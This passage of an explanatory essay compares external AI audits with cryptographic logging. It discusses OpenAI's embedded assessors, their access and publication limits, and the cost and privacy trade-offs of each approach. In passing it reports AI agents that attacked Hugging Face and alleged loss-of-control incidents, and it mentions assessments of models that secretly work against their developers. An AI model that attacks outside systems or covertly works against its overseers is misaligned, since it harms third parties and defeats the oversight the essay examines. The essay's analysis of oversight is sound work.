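Auditors would also check randomly chosen log entries and compare the company's public documents with its private ones. If the company refused access without a good reason, they would assume the worst, as financial auditors can. Of these measures, this assumption is the closest to the browser's rejection of an unlogged certificate, because it penalizes the company for withholding evidence even when nobody knows what the evidence was.

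At level 2, auditors would use a statistical "signature" to check that the model they tested is the one customers use. This part of the proposal is less convincing because Cai and colleagues found that such tests could not tell a model from its quantized copy. Auditors have better access than the customers in that study, but an attested hash would be stronger evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

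In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
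|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a type of training that rewards good results | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
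| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The agreements go well beyond earlier practice, in which evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The length and access of this placement make it closer to level 2 than to level 1.

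Assessors still see far less than an employee can. Transluce, whose pilot lasts six weeks, says so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

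Von Arx is right to stress the messages. Much of the evidence that vindicated the sub-postmasters came from fault reports that Fujitsu's staff wrote for each other and did not expect outsiders to read. Statements prepared for an assessor are less likely to be frank.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of the four assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The post quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that when he asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, nobody had a good answer.

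### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's publication terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the post. Under the November terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said.

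This right to report a refusal may be the most valuable term in the agreements. When a report says that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, readers know that something is missing and roughly where, just as a gap in numbered log entries shows that a record is gone. Without this right, readers could not tell a report with evidence removed from one that never had it.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because most of the agents in the July attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the committee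 but not the public.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no investigation is independent if its subject has the final say over much of its scope and sets different terms for each investigator. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but most of the terms it criticises appear in the assessors' own announcements.

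Some delay and secrecy are easy to justify. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix a problem before assessors publish it, and Korman accepted a similar wait while Microsoft repaired Copilot. Reports also shouldn't include working instructions for an attack. The harder question is who decides whether a passage is dangerous or merely embarrassing. An opinion article in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, suggests giving that decision to a separate reviewer with security expertise. The company could correct factual errors, but the published version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Neither Apollo Research nor Transluce has such a reviewer. The committee that hears Transluce's complaints is not separate, because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

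A court has stronger powers than any of these assessors. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, even if OpenAI doesn't agree on the scope.

### Auditors or cryptography

People who favour audits point out that most of what the public wants to know about AI can't be written as an equation. An auditor inside the lender could ask an underwriter why she approves each refusal in two seconds, find the email telling her to clear the backlog, and conclude that the review is a formality. A proof that every refusal followed an approval would still be valid, because each refusal did follow one. Intent can't be written as an equation either. At OpenAI, the outside researchers learned why the agents attacked Hugging Face by reading the agents' reasoning,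 and they could not have learned this from a hash.

The case for cryptography starts from the weaknesses of auditors. The company being audited usually chooses them, pays them and gives them access, which can make them cautious, as METR's staff admitted after their work at OpenAI. An honest auditor can also be fooled. After fifty interviews, the lender's auditor might still not know that a second program was sending refusal letters. A regulator can check an inclusion proof without knowing who paid for it or whether the lender is honest, and anyone else who checks it gets the same result.

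Supporters of audits can reasonably reply that a company offering proofs also chooses which statements to prove, and will choose ones it can satisfy. Someone has to decide that the two-second approvals matter and that the claim about refusals should have covered them. But an auditor who has to take the company's records on trust can judge only what the company chose to show. The highest level of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues uses cryptography to establish what happened and people to judge it. That seems right to the extent that anyone can afford it.

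**Cost.** Even several million dollars a year is modest for a company that trains frontier models. The estimates may be low, because the researchers at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free model access in a few weeks, which is within the range for a whole level 1 audit. An audit at any of these levels would be out of proportion for a small lender. Cryptography is cheaper in that case, since the lender could send a regulator a daily fingerprint for almost nothing and prove each score from a small credit model in under a second. It is less clear whether cryptography is cheaper for large language models, because proving an answer takes many times more computing than producing it.

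**Trade secrets.** Companies worry that auditors will leak their methods, perhaps to a rival that uses the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and give the full report to the board and sometimes the regulator, while the public gets a shorter one. Some questions can be answered without showing auditors the secret at all. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside protected hardware, where neither side sees the other's material, but only on small systems. A zero-knowledge proof offers stronger protection, but only for the few statements it can cover.

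**Personal data.** A log of loan refusals reveals people's financial troubles, and the longer it is kept, the more a leak would expose. Sharif's format stores hashes of inputs and outputs in place of the data. As with a commitment, each input would need a long random number added before hashing, so that nobody could recover the input by hashing guesses. If the lender later deletes both the input and the random number, the chain remains intact and nobody can learn the input from the remaining hash.

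A dishonest operator can also exploit deletion. Sharif allows a "tombstone", a record that replaces the contents of a deleted one while preserving the chain, so that people can exercise their legal right to have data erased. The lender could use one to blank out the refusal that nobody reviewed. An auditor should therefore count the tombstones and ask to see the deletion request behind each one. Applicants can confirm the requests they made, and a tombstone that no applicant requested needs another explanation.
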